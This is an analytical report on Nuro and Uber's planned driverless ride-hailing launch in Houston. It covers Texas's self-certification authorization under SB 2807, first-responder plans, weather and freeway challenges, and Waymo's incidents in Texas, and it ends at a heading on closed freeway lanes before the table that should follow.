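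Nuro's work in Houston began in 2019, when it started delivering groceries for the supermarket chain Kroger in self-driving Priuses with safety operators. In 2021 it began delivering Domino's pizzas in the Woodland Heights neighborhood with the R2, a small delivery robot with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The R2 was the first autonomous vehicle to receive an exemption from federal vehicle safety standards, which require features, such as mirrors, that a robot with no driver doesn't need.

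Some of this work carries over, because Houston's pedestrians, potholes and badly marked lanes are the same whether the vehicle carries deliveries or passengers. Schwarz said the delivery robots showed that driving skill learned on a small vehicle in a complex city can transfer to others. Nuro has since replaced the sensors it built itself with standard automotive parts, but it trains its perception models on data from several sets of sensors, so the older recordings should still be of some use.

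The pizza robot also had an easier job. It carried no passengers, so it could brake sharply for something that might only be a shadow. *Nuro Perception Stack*, a technical write-up by kvynlim, quotes the company as saying that carrying goods let it put safety ahead of comfort. A robotaxi that braked as readily would annoy its passengers and risk being hit from behind.

Speed makes the bigger difference, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The table assumes the car takes half a second to react, then brakes at 7 meters per second squared on a dry road or 4 on a wet one.

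| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 15 meters | 21 meters |
| 45 mph | 39 meters | 61 meters |
| 70 mph | 86 meters | 138 meters |

On a wet road at 45 miles per hour, the Gravity must detect a stalled car almost three times as far away as the R2 had to at its top speed. On a wet freeway, it must do so six to seven times as far away, and rain also shortens the range of its lidar and cameras. The delivery record provides very little evidence about whether the driving system can do this.

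Nuro's test fleet had nearly 100 Lucid Gravitys across California and Texas in June. In late May, Texas's public registry of authorized companies and their vehicles listed 47 Nuro vehicles. Some of those may be Priuses, since Nuro tests both models throughout the Houston area.

It isn't clear when the Gravitys arrived in Houston. Faisal writes that testing began in both Houston and the Bay Area in December 2025, while Chowdhry wrote in January that it was starting in the Bay Area. The cars were in Houston by April, according to Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for Texas police and firefighters. Every Gravity there still had a safety operator in late November.

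### Houston conditions that need fresh evidence

In that guide, Nuro also says where it intends the Gravity to drive in Texas. Without a safety operator, the car keeps to surface streets with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. With a safety operator, it may also use highways at up to 70. It can drive by day or night, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. If it meets heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice during a trip, it enters a minimal risk condition and waits until the weather improves or a remote operator takes control.

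The car is designed to stop in heavy rain, so Nuro needs to test how well it does so. It has to recognize that light rain has become heavy before it loses too much of its view, then find somewhere to wait outside traffic lanes and away from low spots that are about to flood. A storm can also stop most of the fleet within a few minutes, and every passenger may then want to talk to a remote assistant at once. Nuro can't discover that problem by testing only a handful of cars.

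The guide doesn't list flooding among the conditions in which the car will stop. A rule about heavy rain no longer applies once the rain ends, but water can stay in an underpass for hours afterward. Nuro may handle flooding elsewhere in the software, but it will have to show that the car can tell a shallow puddle from water deep enough to stall it, even when the two look the same from the surface. Waymo's trouble with floodwater in Texas suggests that long experience in drier cities doesn't solve this problem.

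One-way frontage roads, which locals call feeders, run alongside many Houston freeways. Cars leave the freeway at speed and cross several feeder lanes to reach a driveway or a right turn, and Texas law requires traffic already on the feeder to yield to them. A Gravity limited to 45 miles per hour must therefore watch for much faster cars coming from behind and to the left. It couldn't use feeders with a higher posted limit. Bay Area suburbs have few such roads, so the tests there provide little practice with them.

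The companies could open in Houston without using freeways, but the service would be much less useful. A 20-mile trip takes about 22 minutes at an average of 55 miles per hour and 48 minutes at 25. To add freeways, the companies would need evidence of how well the car detects distant objects and what it does when something breaks at 70 miles per hour. The car can usually stop at the curb within seconds on a surface street, but on a freeway it may have to cross four lanes to reach a shoulder, and there may not be one.

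**Rail crossings.** Palo Alto, Mountain View and Sunnyvale all have street crossings on a busy commuter rail line, so Nuro may already have some driverless experience with gates and warning lights. In Houston, long freight trains can also block a street for many minutes. The car must never stop on the tracks when traffic ahead stops, and it has to decide when a detour is better than waiting.

Heat is probably Nuro's smallest concern, since Las Vegas is hotter than Houston and Lucid tests for extreme temperatures. Humidity could still cause trouble, because moisture can condense on the outside of air-conditioned glass and block the view of a camera behind it, even on a clear morning.

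Nuro has had test cars in Houston through a full summer, so it has presumably recorded plenty of bad weather. It has not yet shown publicly how the cars handle such weather without an operator.

### Counting back from mid-2027

The simplest way to estimate Houston's schedule is to assume that it follows the Bay Area's. If the Bay Area opens on 31 March and Houston on 30 June, each Houston milestone would come three months after the same milestone in the Bay Area.

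| Stage | Bay Area | Houston, at the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous road tests with safety operators | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| Employee rides with safety operators | early April 2026 | early July 2026 |
| Driverless testing | 24 November 2026 | 23 February 2027 |
| Public service | by 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 |

The Houston launch is roughly on schedule for the first stage. It looks late for the second, employee rides, because early July has passed and the rides announced so far were in the Bay Area. If Nuro had to repeat the full seven months between employee rides and driverless testing in Houston, the launch would miss mid-2027 by a wide margin. To meet that date, Nuro would have to shorten that stage or run it alongside others.

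The last interval matters most. It is 18 weeks if measured from 24 November to 31 March, which gives the late February date in the table. If the Bay Area opened on 1 January instead, the interval would be just over five weeks, and Houston could wait until about 23 May to begin driverless testing. That would be very fast for a city with so many new conditions. Driverless testing in Houston should probably begin between late February and early April 2027, since a May start would leave almost no time to fix problems.

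Preparing a second city will probably take less time than the first. Nuro will use the same vehicle, so it won't have to prove again that the backup brakes work or that the car stops safely when its computer fails. The remote assistants will have had practice. Uber will have seen how passengers behave, and employee rides in the Bay Area will already have exposed many faults in the app and the cabin.

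Nuro's work in Tokyo is another reason for optimism. In March 2026 the company published *One Model, All Roads*, about "zero-shot" driving in Tokyo, which means driving there without first training on data from the city. If the system can handle Tokyo, where people drive on the left, it should be able to handle Houston. But to justify removing the operator, it would have to drive in Houston every day with almost no serious mistakes, which is far harder than completing a demonstration drive in a new city.

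Testing in Houston could also slow down because the same engineers will probably be supporting a new public service in California at the same time. The cars in Houston and Mountain View run the same software, so a serious crash in Mountain View could stop testing in both cities. Spring storms would give Nuro valuable evidence about driving in rain, but they could also prevent driverless driving on many days, since the cars aren't meant to operate in heavy rain.

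The 18-week interval remains a plan until the Bay Area service opens. If that opening were delayed another month, to the end of April, and Houston took just as long, driverless testing in Houston would need to begin by about 24 January.

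## Getting permission to run driverless cars in Texas

Before a company can carry paying passengers in driverless cars in Texas, it must fill in a free online form, sign six statements about its vehicles and send the state a guide for police and firefighters. The state does not test the cars first, and it has to approve the application if it is complete. Nuro appears to have done all of this by late May 2026, so permission is unlikely to delay the Houston launch. The authorization is also weak evidence that the cars are safe, because it is so easy to get.

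### How Texas came to require an authorization

Texas legislators first passed a law on driverless cars in 2017. Senate Bill 2205 gave the state authority to regulate them and overrode local authority, according to the City of Austin. A company could run a car with nobody inside, without prior approval from any agency, if the car could obey traffic law, had a recording device, met federal requirements, and had a Texas title, registration and insurance. Austin Monitor calls the result "a kind of legal grey area".

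Senate Bill 2807 (SB 2807), which began as a trucking bill, introduced the authorization requirement in 2025. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) still gives its purpose as letting trucking companies install safety equipment without turning their independent contractors into employees. The state transportation department, TxDOT (2025), told a task force that August that legislators had then added the contents of a separate bill on driverless vehicles. Bryant's rival proposal, *H.B. No. 5426*, would have had the state's licensing commission handle authorization.

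The House passed SB 2807 by 96 votes to 42. The bill needed 100 votes, two-thirds of the members, to take effect immediately, so it took effect on 1 September 2025. The agencies' rules came into force on 27 February 2026, and companies had 90 days to comply before enforcement began on 28 May. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles announced the application system in April (TxDMV, 2026), leaving companies about five weeks to apply before enforcement.

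### Which trips need an authorization

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company needs TxDMV's authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially on public roads without a human driver. The law defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. A safety operator counts as a human driver under this definition, so Nuro's current tests in Houston, which use safety operators, don't need authorization.

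The June announcement left open the possibility of a public launch with safety operators in the cars. Such a launch wouldn't need an authorization either, so Texas could not stop it by withholding or suspending one.

Remote assistants don't count as human drivers because they are not in the car. TxDMV confirmed this during the rulemaking in response to a question from the City of Austin (*Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles*, 2025). If a Nuro employee steered a Gravity from an office, the car would still need an authorization to carry a paying rider.

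It is less clear whether driverless testing requires authorization. Read literally, the law doesn't require it for an empty Lucid Gravity, because the car carries neither passengers nor goods. If an Uber employee rides in the back seat, the car probably does need authorization. Austin asked whether companies new to Texas must get authorization before testing and mapping, and TxDMV replied that the answer depends on the facts. This matters little to Nuro if it already has an authorization, but a newcomer that operates without a required one commits a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

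### What the application asks for

The applicant gives its name, contact details and state file number, then lists the identification number, year, make and model of every vehicle it intends to run. It also provides a signed statement that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws;
- has a recording device installed by the maker of the car or of the driving system;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law;
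- can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the liability insurance, or self-insurance, that the law requires for its use.

These conditions also apply to cars with a safety operator whenever the driving system is engaged. The maker of the vehicle or driving system may sign the statement in place of the applicant. For example, if Uber applied, Nuro could sign it.

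Finally, the applicant certifies that the Texas Department of Public Safety has its first responder interaction plan, a guide for police, firefighters and medics. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization has no fee and doesn't expire.

Under the law, TxDMV "shall approve" an application once it has verified that the application meets its rules, and it has no power to demand more. When a member of the public asked that driverless cars pass a driving test, and the City of Dallas asked that companies submit their crash history, TxDMV told both that this was outside its authority. The system is therefore one of self-certification, in which the company decides whether its cars are ready and signs its name to that decision.

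The statement about minimal risk conditions shows how much the form leaves out. A car that stops in a live traffic lane could arguably meet the law's definition, and so could one that drives to a parking lot first. The second car is plainly safer, but applicants would sign the same statement for either.

TxDMV also concluded that it can't require companies to report a major change to the operational design domain or to a car's speed capability. Nuro itself chose the limit of 45 miles per hour on driverless Gravitys in Texas. If it later decided to send driverless cars onto Houston's freeways at 70 miles per hour, it might have to revise its first responder plan, but it wouldn't have to ask TxDMV. This would save the companies time when they expand, but no state official would check the evidence before the cars began driving at freeway speeds.

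### Nuro's plan for police, firefighters and medics

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new requirements to cases where robotaxis blocked first responders. SB 2807 requires each plan to explain how to reach a support specialist while the car is operating, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether the driving system is engaged.

Nuro's plan for Texas is dated April 2026. In June, Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed a filed plan from Nuro but none from Uber or Lucid.

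Nuro tells officers to use lights and sirens as usual for a traffic stop. The Gravity should detect them, stop, cut power to its motors, lock its brakes and turn on its hazard lights. Officers may approach from either side but should not stand in front of or behind the car. Insurance papers are in the glove compartment. The car will not drive off by itself until an officer tells Nuro's remote staff by phone that it may.

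After a crash, the Gravity does not drive itself again. Responders call an emergency hotline, give the license plate or the number painted on the car, and wait for a Nuro team to tow it. If the car is only in the way, remote staff may be able to move it.

This arrangement could delay firefighters if an empty Lucid Gravity blocked their station. Nuro tells responders to phone the hotline to find out whether an empty car's driving system is on. The crew must find the number, get an answer and identify the car before anyone can move it. One call may take a minute or two, but in a storm the hotline could get many calls when the fire department was busiest.

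Under the plan, Nuro's own specialists answer the emergency hotline, a detail the launch announcement left open. Uber or a contractor could still handle ordinary passenger calls.

Most of the remaining pages about the Gravity cover its battery. To shut off the high-voltage system, a firefighter lifts a cover under the hood and unplugs a marked loop of cable, or cuts it on both sides of the label. The airbag controller stays powered until someone also disconnects two smaller batteries. The outside door handles and windows then stop working and the parking brake can't be released, so it makes sense to open the doors first. If the main battery burns, crews should use only water on it, or let it burn if nobody is in danger. It can catch fire again later, especially when someone moves the car.

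The plan contains mistakes. Nuro lists engine oil among the liquids that could leak from the Gravity, which is electric. It also gives the electrolyte of the car's lithium-ion battery as potassium hydroxide, which is used in nickel-metal hydride batteries like the Prius's. These look like copying errors and probably wouldn't change what a fire crew does, but the state published the plan with the errors in it. SB 2807 requires a company to provide a plan, but filing one doesn't prove that an official has checked it.

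The plan also lists Nuro as the owner of the vehicles. That is suitable for a test fleet, but Uber and its fleet partners intend to own the cars in the Houston service, so Nuro will have to update the plan before launch.

### Who needs which permission

The authorization holder does not have to own the cars. SB 2807 distinguishes between the two, directing police to issue traffic citations to the holder or, if a car isn't running under an authorization, to its owner. Nuro could therefore add Uber's Gravitys to its own authorization, or Uber or a fleet partner could apply separately. The companies have not announced who will hold the authorization for the Houston service.

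| Requirement | Who would probably meet it | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TxDMV authorization | Nuro | List the cars for the Houston service |
| First responder interaction plan | Nuro | Change the owner and correct the errors |
| Ride-hailing permit | Uber | Little, since Uber already arranges rides in Texas |
| Title, registration and insurance | Uber or its fleet partner | Complete for each car after delivery |

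If a driverless Gravity runs a red light on Westheimer, the officer writes the ticket to the authorization holder, not the passenger. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a handout for police, defines the "operator" as whoever causes the driving system to engage. The statute, which takes precedence, instead treats the driving system itself as the operator once it is engaged.

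SB 2807 does not specify who pays when a driverless car injures someone. An injured cyclist would have to rely on ordinary Texas negligence and product liability law, and would probably sue Nuro, Lucid and Uber together. The companies' contracts could shift the cost among them, whatever the court decided about fault.

Uber's own duties come from ride-hailing law. Under SB 2807, a business that takes payment for arranging driverless rides through an app is a transportation network company, the same legal category as Uber's human-driven service. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation oversees these companies. Uber may legally use cars that it owns or cars that someone else, such as a fleet partner, operates under contract.

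Rules about drivers apply to the car itself where possible, so insurance rules still apply but driver's license rules do not. SB 2807 also exempts companies that use driverless cars from the state's accessibility pilot program for ride-hailing. Wheelchair users in Houston will therefore depend on federal disability law and what Uber chooses to provide.

SB 2807 applies the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to driverless cars. The Texas Insurance Code requires at least $1 million of liability coverage per incident during a ride, and much less while a driver is logged in and waiting for a request. A serious injury can cost more than $1 million, so the minimum won't always cover a victim's losses. Uber and Nuro have a strong reason to buy more coverage, since victims' lawyers would pursue them for the rest.

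### What the Texas registry can show

TxDMV runs a lookup page where anyone can check whether a company has an authorization and which vehicles it has listed. Police also use the page at the roadside. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the page and a process for public complaints.

In the week enforcement began, Parameter counted 47 Nuro vehicles in the registry, compared with 577 for Waymo, 317 for Avride and 35 for Amazon's Zoox. Companies manage their own vehicle lists once TxDMV has approved the company, so Nuro's entry implies that it already had an authorization. The count is now six months old, and Nuro can add or delete cars at any time, so the current entry is a better basis for judging the schedule.

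A larger number of registered vehicles would not by itself mean that a launch was close. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, including 285 on a single day, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). The registry can also lag slightly, because a company has 30 days to report an added vehicle.

Two changes would matter for Houston: a batch of 2027 Gravitys on Nuro's list, which would suggest that production cars were arriving, and a new entry for Uber or an unfamiliar fleet company. Neither would show how many miles the cars had driven, where they could go or how often they had crashed, because TxDMV doesn't collect that information in the application.

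### Why Houston can't write its own rules

SB 2807 bars cities and other local governments from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of driverless vehicles. Houston therefore can't cap the fleet, keep the cars out of a neighborhood during a flood, or require Nuro to share its data. The 2017 law also barred state agencies from regulating driverless vehicles. In 2025, the legislature lifted that restriction for state agencies, provided they don't discriminate against driverless vehicles, but kept it for cities.

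Austin tried to gain some influence through the state's rules instead. It asked TxDMV to require companies to train local emergency crews before deployment, share their responder plans with cities, and report routes, collisions and fleet sizes. TxDMV answered that it had no authority to require any of this.

Houston police can still stop and ticket a Gravity like any other car. The city can also ask for cooperation, and Nuro has some reason to agree because it needs the fire department to be familiar with its cars. But Houston has no dashboard of incidents involving driverless vehicles, according to ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026), although Austin publishes one. Residents who want a local record will have to compile one from state and federal sources.

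Airports are a partial exception to the state's ban on local regulation. Houston owns both Bush Intercontinental and Hobby, and Texas ride-hailing law lets airport owners regulate and charge the companies that pick up there. The city could presumably require Uber to sign an airport agreement and use a designated pickup area. Its power to exclude driverless cars while admitting Uber's human drivers is less certain, since that would look like the local regulation SB 2807 forbids.

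The airports may not matter at launch, because Bush Intercontinental is more than 20 miles from downtown, a long ride for a car that doesn't use freeways.

### How Texas could take a car off the road

TxDMV may suspend or restrict a car for safety reasons only if it finds that the car is not in safe operating condition and that running it endangers the public. To meet the legal standard for endangerment, the car's operation must have caused "serious bodily injury" or be likely to cause it. The Texas Penal Code defines this as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or that causes death, permanent serious disfigurement, or the long-term loss or impairment of a body part or organ.

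To meet the statute's standard, a serious injury must be likely, although TxDMV's handout uses the looser phrase "could result in" serious injury. A Gravity that kept turning in front of oncoming trucks would meet the standard even if it hadn't hit anyone, but one that blocked a lane every afternoon would not. Running past a stopped school bus might, depending on how close the children were. The public can file complaints, but TxDMV has warned that it is unlikely to take administrative action on those that fall below the standard.

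Suppose TxDMV decides in the summer of 2027 that Nuro's Gravitys have a dangerous fault, and Nuro contests the case at every stage. TxDMV must first allow a "reasonable period" for a fix. The law doesn't specify how long that is, so the table assumes 14 days. It also assumes everyone uses the full time allowed.

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | TxDMV sends Nuro a notice with its evidence and the sanction it intends |
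| 14 | The time to correct the fault runs out |
| 15 | TxDMV issues a decision to suspend |
| 25 | Last day for Nuro to ask TxDMV for a review |
| 35 | Last day for TxDMV to complete the review; the suspension takes effect |
| 45 | Last day for Nuro to ask for a hearing |
| 55 | Last day for TxDMV to send the case to the State Office of Administrative Hearings |
| 95 | Last day for the hearing |

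If the hearing has not happened by day 95, Nuro automatically gets its authorization back. Under the statute, the 60 days for the hearing run from the final determination on day 35. In its program summary, TxDMV counts them from the date it files the case, which would put the deadline at day 115. A company relying on the statute could therefore put its cars back on the road 20 days earlier.

These are calendar days, though a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day. If Nuro did not ask for a review, the suspension would take effect on day 26.

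The first five weeks are more worrying, because nothing in this procedure stops the cars during that time. Nuro could also end the case at any point by correcting the fault and certifying that it had done so. It would have to explain the correction, perhaps by identifying a software change, but the law doesn't require TxDMV to test it. In practice, a company whose car had just killed someone would probably stop its fleet long before day 35, if only because of the lawsuits.

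TxDMV can act faster over missing documents. It can ask for updated documents at any time, including when it suspects a safety problem, and may suspend the authorization immediately if the company misses the deadline, which is normally five days. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, wanted ten business days, but TxDMV kept the shorter deadline. The suspension ends once the documents arrive, so this power does little to stop a company that responds promptly from driving. It could still be useful after a crash, when an executive might hesitate to sign again that every car can obey the law.

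### How California's permits differ

In California, a robotaxi company needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers, and its approval depends on whether the car has a safety operator and whether riders pay.

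Nuro has had to go through these stages in order. In 2026, it asked the state for an exemption concerning the commission's "drivered pilot", in which passengers ride with a safety operator. Its two-county permit for driverless testing in California has the same 45-mile-per-hour limit as its plan for Texas, but the California limit is a condition of the permit, so Nuro would need the state's approval to exceed it.

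To open in the Bay Area in early 2027, Nuro and Uber need more than a testing permit. They also need permission to deploy the cars and to charge for rides without a safety operator. California's latest testing and deployment rules date from 28 April 2026, according to CalMatters' record of a legislative hearing, so the agencies are working with a recently revised system.

If California were slow to approve the service, Texas law would not prevent the companies from opening in Houston first. But they would then start without the practice that a Bay Area service is supposed to give them, and the first ordinary passengers would be in Houston.

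Requiring more permits doesn't eliminate problems. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, November 2026) reported that San Diego transportation officials wanted more local power after a ban on Waymo's use of California freeways and an incident at a trolley station. The freeway ban was a narrow restriction on one kind of road. Texas could impose a similar restriction on an authorization holder only through the serious-injury procedure.

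### The dispute over self-certification

Critics of the Texas system want the state to keep checking the cars after they enter service. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas describes a "dynamic" certification that would track a vehicle's performance over time, including in conditions it has not encountered before. In Houston, that might mean reassessing the cars when Nuro adds freeways or after the first season of heavy storms.

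Matt McElearney, a captain in the Austin Fire Department, told Axios that responders had repeatedly reported vehicles that did not recognize hand signals or school bus stop arms. These complaints are relevant to the form, on which an applicant declares that its cars can do six things, including obey traffic law. McElearney also wants emergency crews to have more power to take control of a car and wants rules to protect the fleets from hackers.

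Shweta Shrivastava, a Waymo manager, replied that the company has a comprehensive safety framework and finds most problems through its own monitoring before anyone reports them. She added that Waymo would like other companies to think similarly. This is a reasonable defense of Waymo, but it doesn't help a regulator dealing with a less careful company.

A better argument for self-certification is that a state driving test would catch only crude faults, because the rare and dangerous ones would be unlikely to appear while an examiner was in the car. That objection applies to a one-time test, but Topcu proposes continuing checks. Regular reports of mileage, crashes and stranded cars would cost the companies little and give the state data to compare with their signed statements.

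Trade groups for carmakers and driverless-vehicle companies supported TxDMV's rules, as did Lyft, Uber's main American ride-hailing competitor. In testimony to the state senate, Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) argued that three months was too short to judge the program. The think tank recommended collecting good data first, especially from TxDMV's reviews of complaints. But because TxDMV concentrates on complaints about serious injury, those reviews may reveal little about the everyday failures that frustrate fire crews.

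Public opinion in Houston favors stricter rules. In a June 2026 survey by SAVE-US, a group that campaigns on driverless-car safety, only 22% of respondents in Houston considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 36% in Austin. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 80% to 83% across the three cities wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and 72% to 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. FOX 4 does not give the sample size or question wording, and the sponsor has a position to promote, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But even if the true figure for Houston were twice as high, fewer than half of residents would consider driverless cars safe.

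### What federal law adds

The federal government sets safety standards for vehicle equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The Lucid Gravity keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so it doesn't need the kind of exemption that Nuro's pizza-delivery robot did. No federal standard measures how well an automated system drives, so an applicant in Texas can truthfully state that its system complies with federal law without showing that it can handle, for example, an unprotected left turn.

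Senator Ted Cruz of Texas complained about this gap at a hearing in February 2026. He blamed the lack of clear federal standards and a patchwork of state laws for slowing the industry, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. CBS News reported that about half the states have their own laws, and that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to companies testing on public roads "with no guardrails". The industry's trade association also asked for a national framework in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (Farrah, 2026). In July, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). If such standards became law before the Houston launch, Nuro might have to change its hotline procedures.

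The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already requires companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving system is in use, under a standing order first issued in 2021. The agency publishes data from these reports, which partly makes up for TxDMV not being able to ask for crash histories. But the reports don't include the miles driven by each fleet, so readers can't calculate a company's crash rate from them alone.

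The agency can also investigate a defect and press for a recall. A recall of the Nuro Driver's software would affect the Gravitys in both Houston and California, and it could fix a fault that did not meet the serious-injury threshold in Texas.

### What the legislature could change in 2027

The next regular session of the Texas Legislature opens on 12 January 2027 and ends by 31 May, just before the planned launch. Legislators filed more than 1,200 bills on the first day they could, according to *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026). No bill on driverless vehicles had attracted much notice by early December, but one could easily have been filed unnoticed, and members can file more bills until mid-March.

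Texas lawmakers are likely to take up driverless cars again. The Texas Senate's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) shows that its transportation committee met on 25 August to study how agencies had carried out SB 2807, measure the effect of driverless vehicles on collisions, and recommend changes. *Marijuana Would Be Legalized Statewide In Texas Under New Bills* (Angell, 2026) reports that Democrats won the statewide offices and a majority in the House in November. A stricter law isn't certain, because support for driverless cars has crossed party lines in Texas, but the 2025 votes are no longer a good guide to how the legislature would vote.

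Even a strict law would probably come too late to stop a mid-2027 opening. Unless two-thirds of each chamber vote for immediate effect, a new Texas law can't take effect until about 90 days after the session ends, which would be the end of August. Agencies then need time to write rules. Enforcement of SB 2807 began almost a year after the final vote. On the same timetable, any new safety checks would start applying to the Houston service in spring 2028, when it might have been carrying passengers for nine months or more.

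## Entering a city where Waymo already operates

If Uber opens in Houston at the end of June 2027, Waymo will have been carrying passengers there for about 16 months. Waymo's service is open to everyone and runs day and night, but it covers a small part of the city and doesn't use freeways. Nuro will also need to avoid the mistakes Waymo's cars have made on Texas roads.

### Waymo's service in Houston

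Waymo took its first public riders in Houston on 24 February 2026, after several months of testing, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026). Waymo's launch announcement, *Ready to Ride* (2026), does not say when the company began testing without safety operators, so it is unclear how long Waymo needed for that stage, which Nuro has yet to begin in the city.

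Waymo's Houston riders needed an invitation at first. Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026) reports that the service started with dozens of Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs in about 25 square miles, including downtown, Montrose and the Heights. KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, put the fleet at "a couple dozen". Waymo's service area in Austin was more than five times as large.

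In May, Waymo was expanding its Houston service area to 50 square miles before the soccer World Cup, according to Axios' *Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup* (2026). The additions included NRG Stadium, East Downtown and the Texas Medical Center. The larger area is still only about 8% of the city's roughly 640 square miles.

Waymo opened the service to everyone on 20 August (*From the road*, 2026), after an invitation-only stage of just under six months. By then, more than 100,000 people from its interest list had ridden. If Uber took as long, a service launched for selected riders in June 2027 would not open to everyone until December.

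The cars run 24 hours a day, seven days a week, according to Waymo's help page *Service areas*. Waymo has never offered freeway rides in Houston. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it offered them before November: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo did not mention airport rides when it opened to everyone in Houston, but it is further along elsewhere in Texas. In August it was testing at Dallas Love Field and planned to start driverless tests on Dallas freeways, according to its *From the road* (2026) post for Dallas. In October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, with service to the airport, according to its *From the road* (2026) post of 14 October.

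Waymo's Houston announcements don't include fares or waiting times. Both will matter to Uber, because cheap Waymo rides would make it harder for each Lucid Gravity to break even. The two services are also likely to compete for the same trips at first, because Nuro plans to keep its driverless cars off freeways too, which limits both to fairly short rides on city streets.

### How many cars Waymo has in Texas

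Waymo had 577 vehicles in the Texas registry in late May 2026. By 1 September it had 736, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi fleets. About one in seven of those was a newer model built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and the rest were Jaguars. In early December, Platform Aeronaut put Waymo's active Texas fleet at 1,259, more than twice the May figure.

| Company | Texas vehicles, late May | Texas vehicles, early December |
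| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 577 | 1,259 |
| Avride | 317 | 344 |
| Nuro | 47 | 47 |
| Zoox | 35 | 15 |

The December figures are the website's estimates, so they may not match the registry exactly. Nuro's total didn't change in six months, which suggests that production Gravitys for Houston had not yet started arriving.

These totals cover the whole state, and the registry doesn't show which city a car works in, so the size of Waymo's current Houston fleet is unknown. Waymo's cars are spread over Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). An even split would give Houston about 315, but the split is probably uneven, since San Antonio had only a few dozen in September. Waymo's figure of "dozens" for Houston dates from February and is surely out of date.

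### The wrong-way car at the HOV lane

In March 2026, a month after Waymo launched in Houston, someone filmed one of its cars downtown trying to enter a bus and carpool (HOV) lane in the wrong direction. ABC13 mentions the incident but gives no cause or fix, so it is unclear whether Waymo has solved the problem.

Many of Houston's HOV lanes are a single lane between concrete barriers, and their traffic reverses during the day, so a ramp that is an entrance in the morning may be an exit in the afternoon. A map with one fixed direction would be dangerously wrong for half the day. This may not be what happened in March, but it is an obvious thing for Nuro to test. Staying off freeways doesn't remove the risk, because some of the ramps start on downtown streets.

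### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

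The sensors had therefore detected the danger, and the error was in planning the car's response. Nuro intends to drive on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, so its Gravitys would use this kind of road.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, keeping them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It also suspended service in San Antonio. It then recalled the driving system in all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. This kind of recall is a formal safety notice that requires the company to fix the defect. The cars can stay on the road because Waymo owns them and can change their software or driving limits remotely. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still working on a final remedy.

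Despite the restrictions, floodwater stranded another empty Waymo car in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo paused service there, and in Houston and Dallas as a precaution before forecast storms, according to Quartz (2026). The restrictions depended on predicting which roads would flood, and a sudden downpour can make those predictions wrong within minutes.

San Antonio riders waited five months for the service to return. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had by then improved how its cars detect floodwater and adjust their route, and made its weather alerts react faster. Quartz reported that service on city streets continued in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, so CultureMap appears to have confused the recall with a withdrawal when it states that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 cars nationwide after the Atlanta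 incident.

It is too early to know whether the new software works, because it has not yet been used during a Texas spring. Waymo still stops its cars in severe weather. In late November, it paused rides across the Bay Area because of storms, according to Platform Aeronaut's news list. Nuro's plan to stop in heavy rain is cautious, but it is similar to what Waymo, the most experienced robotaxi company, already does.

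### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried repeatedly in 2026 to stop its cars from driving into closed freeway lanes. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The others come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

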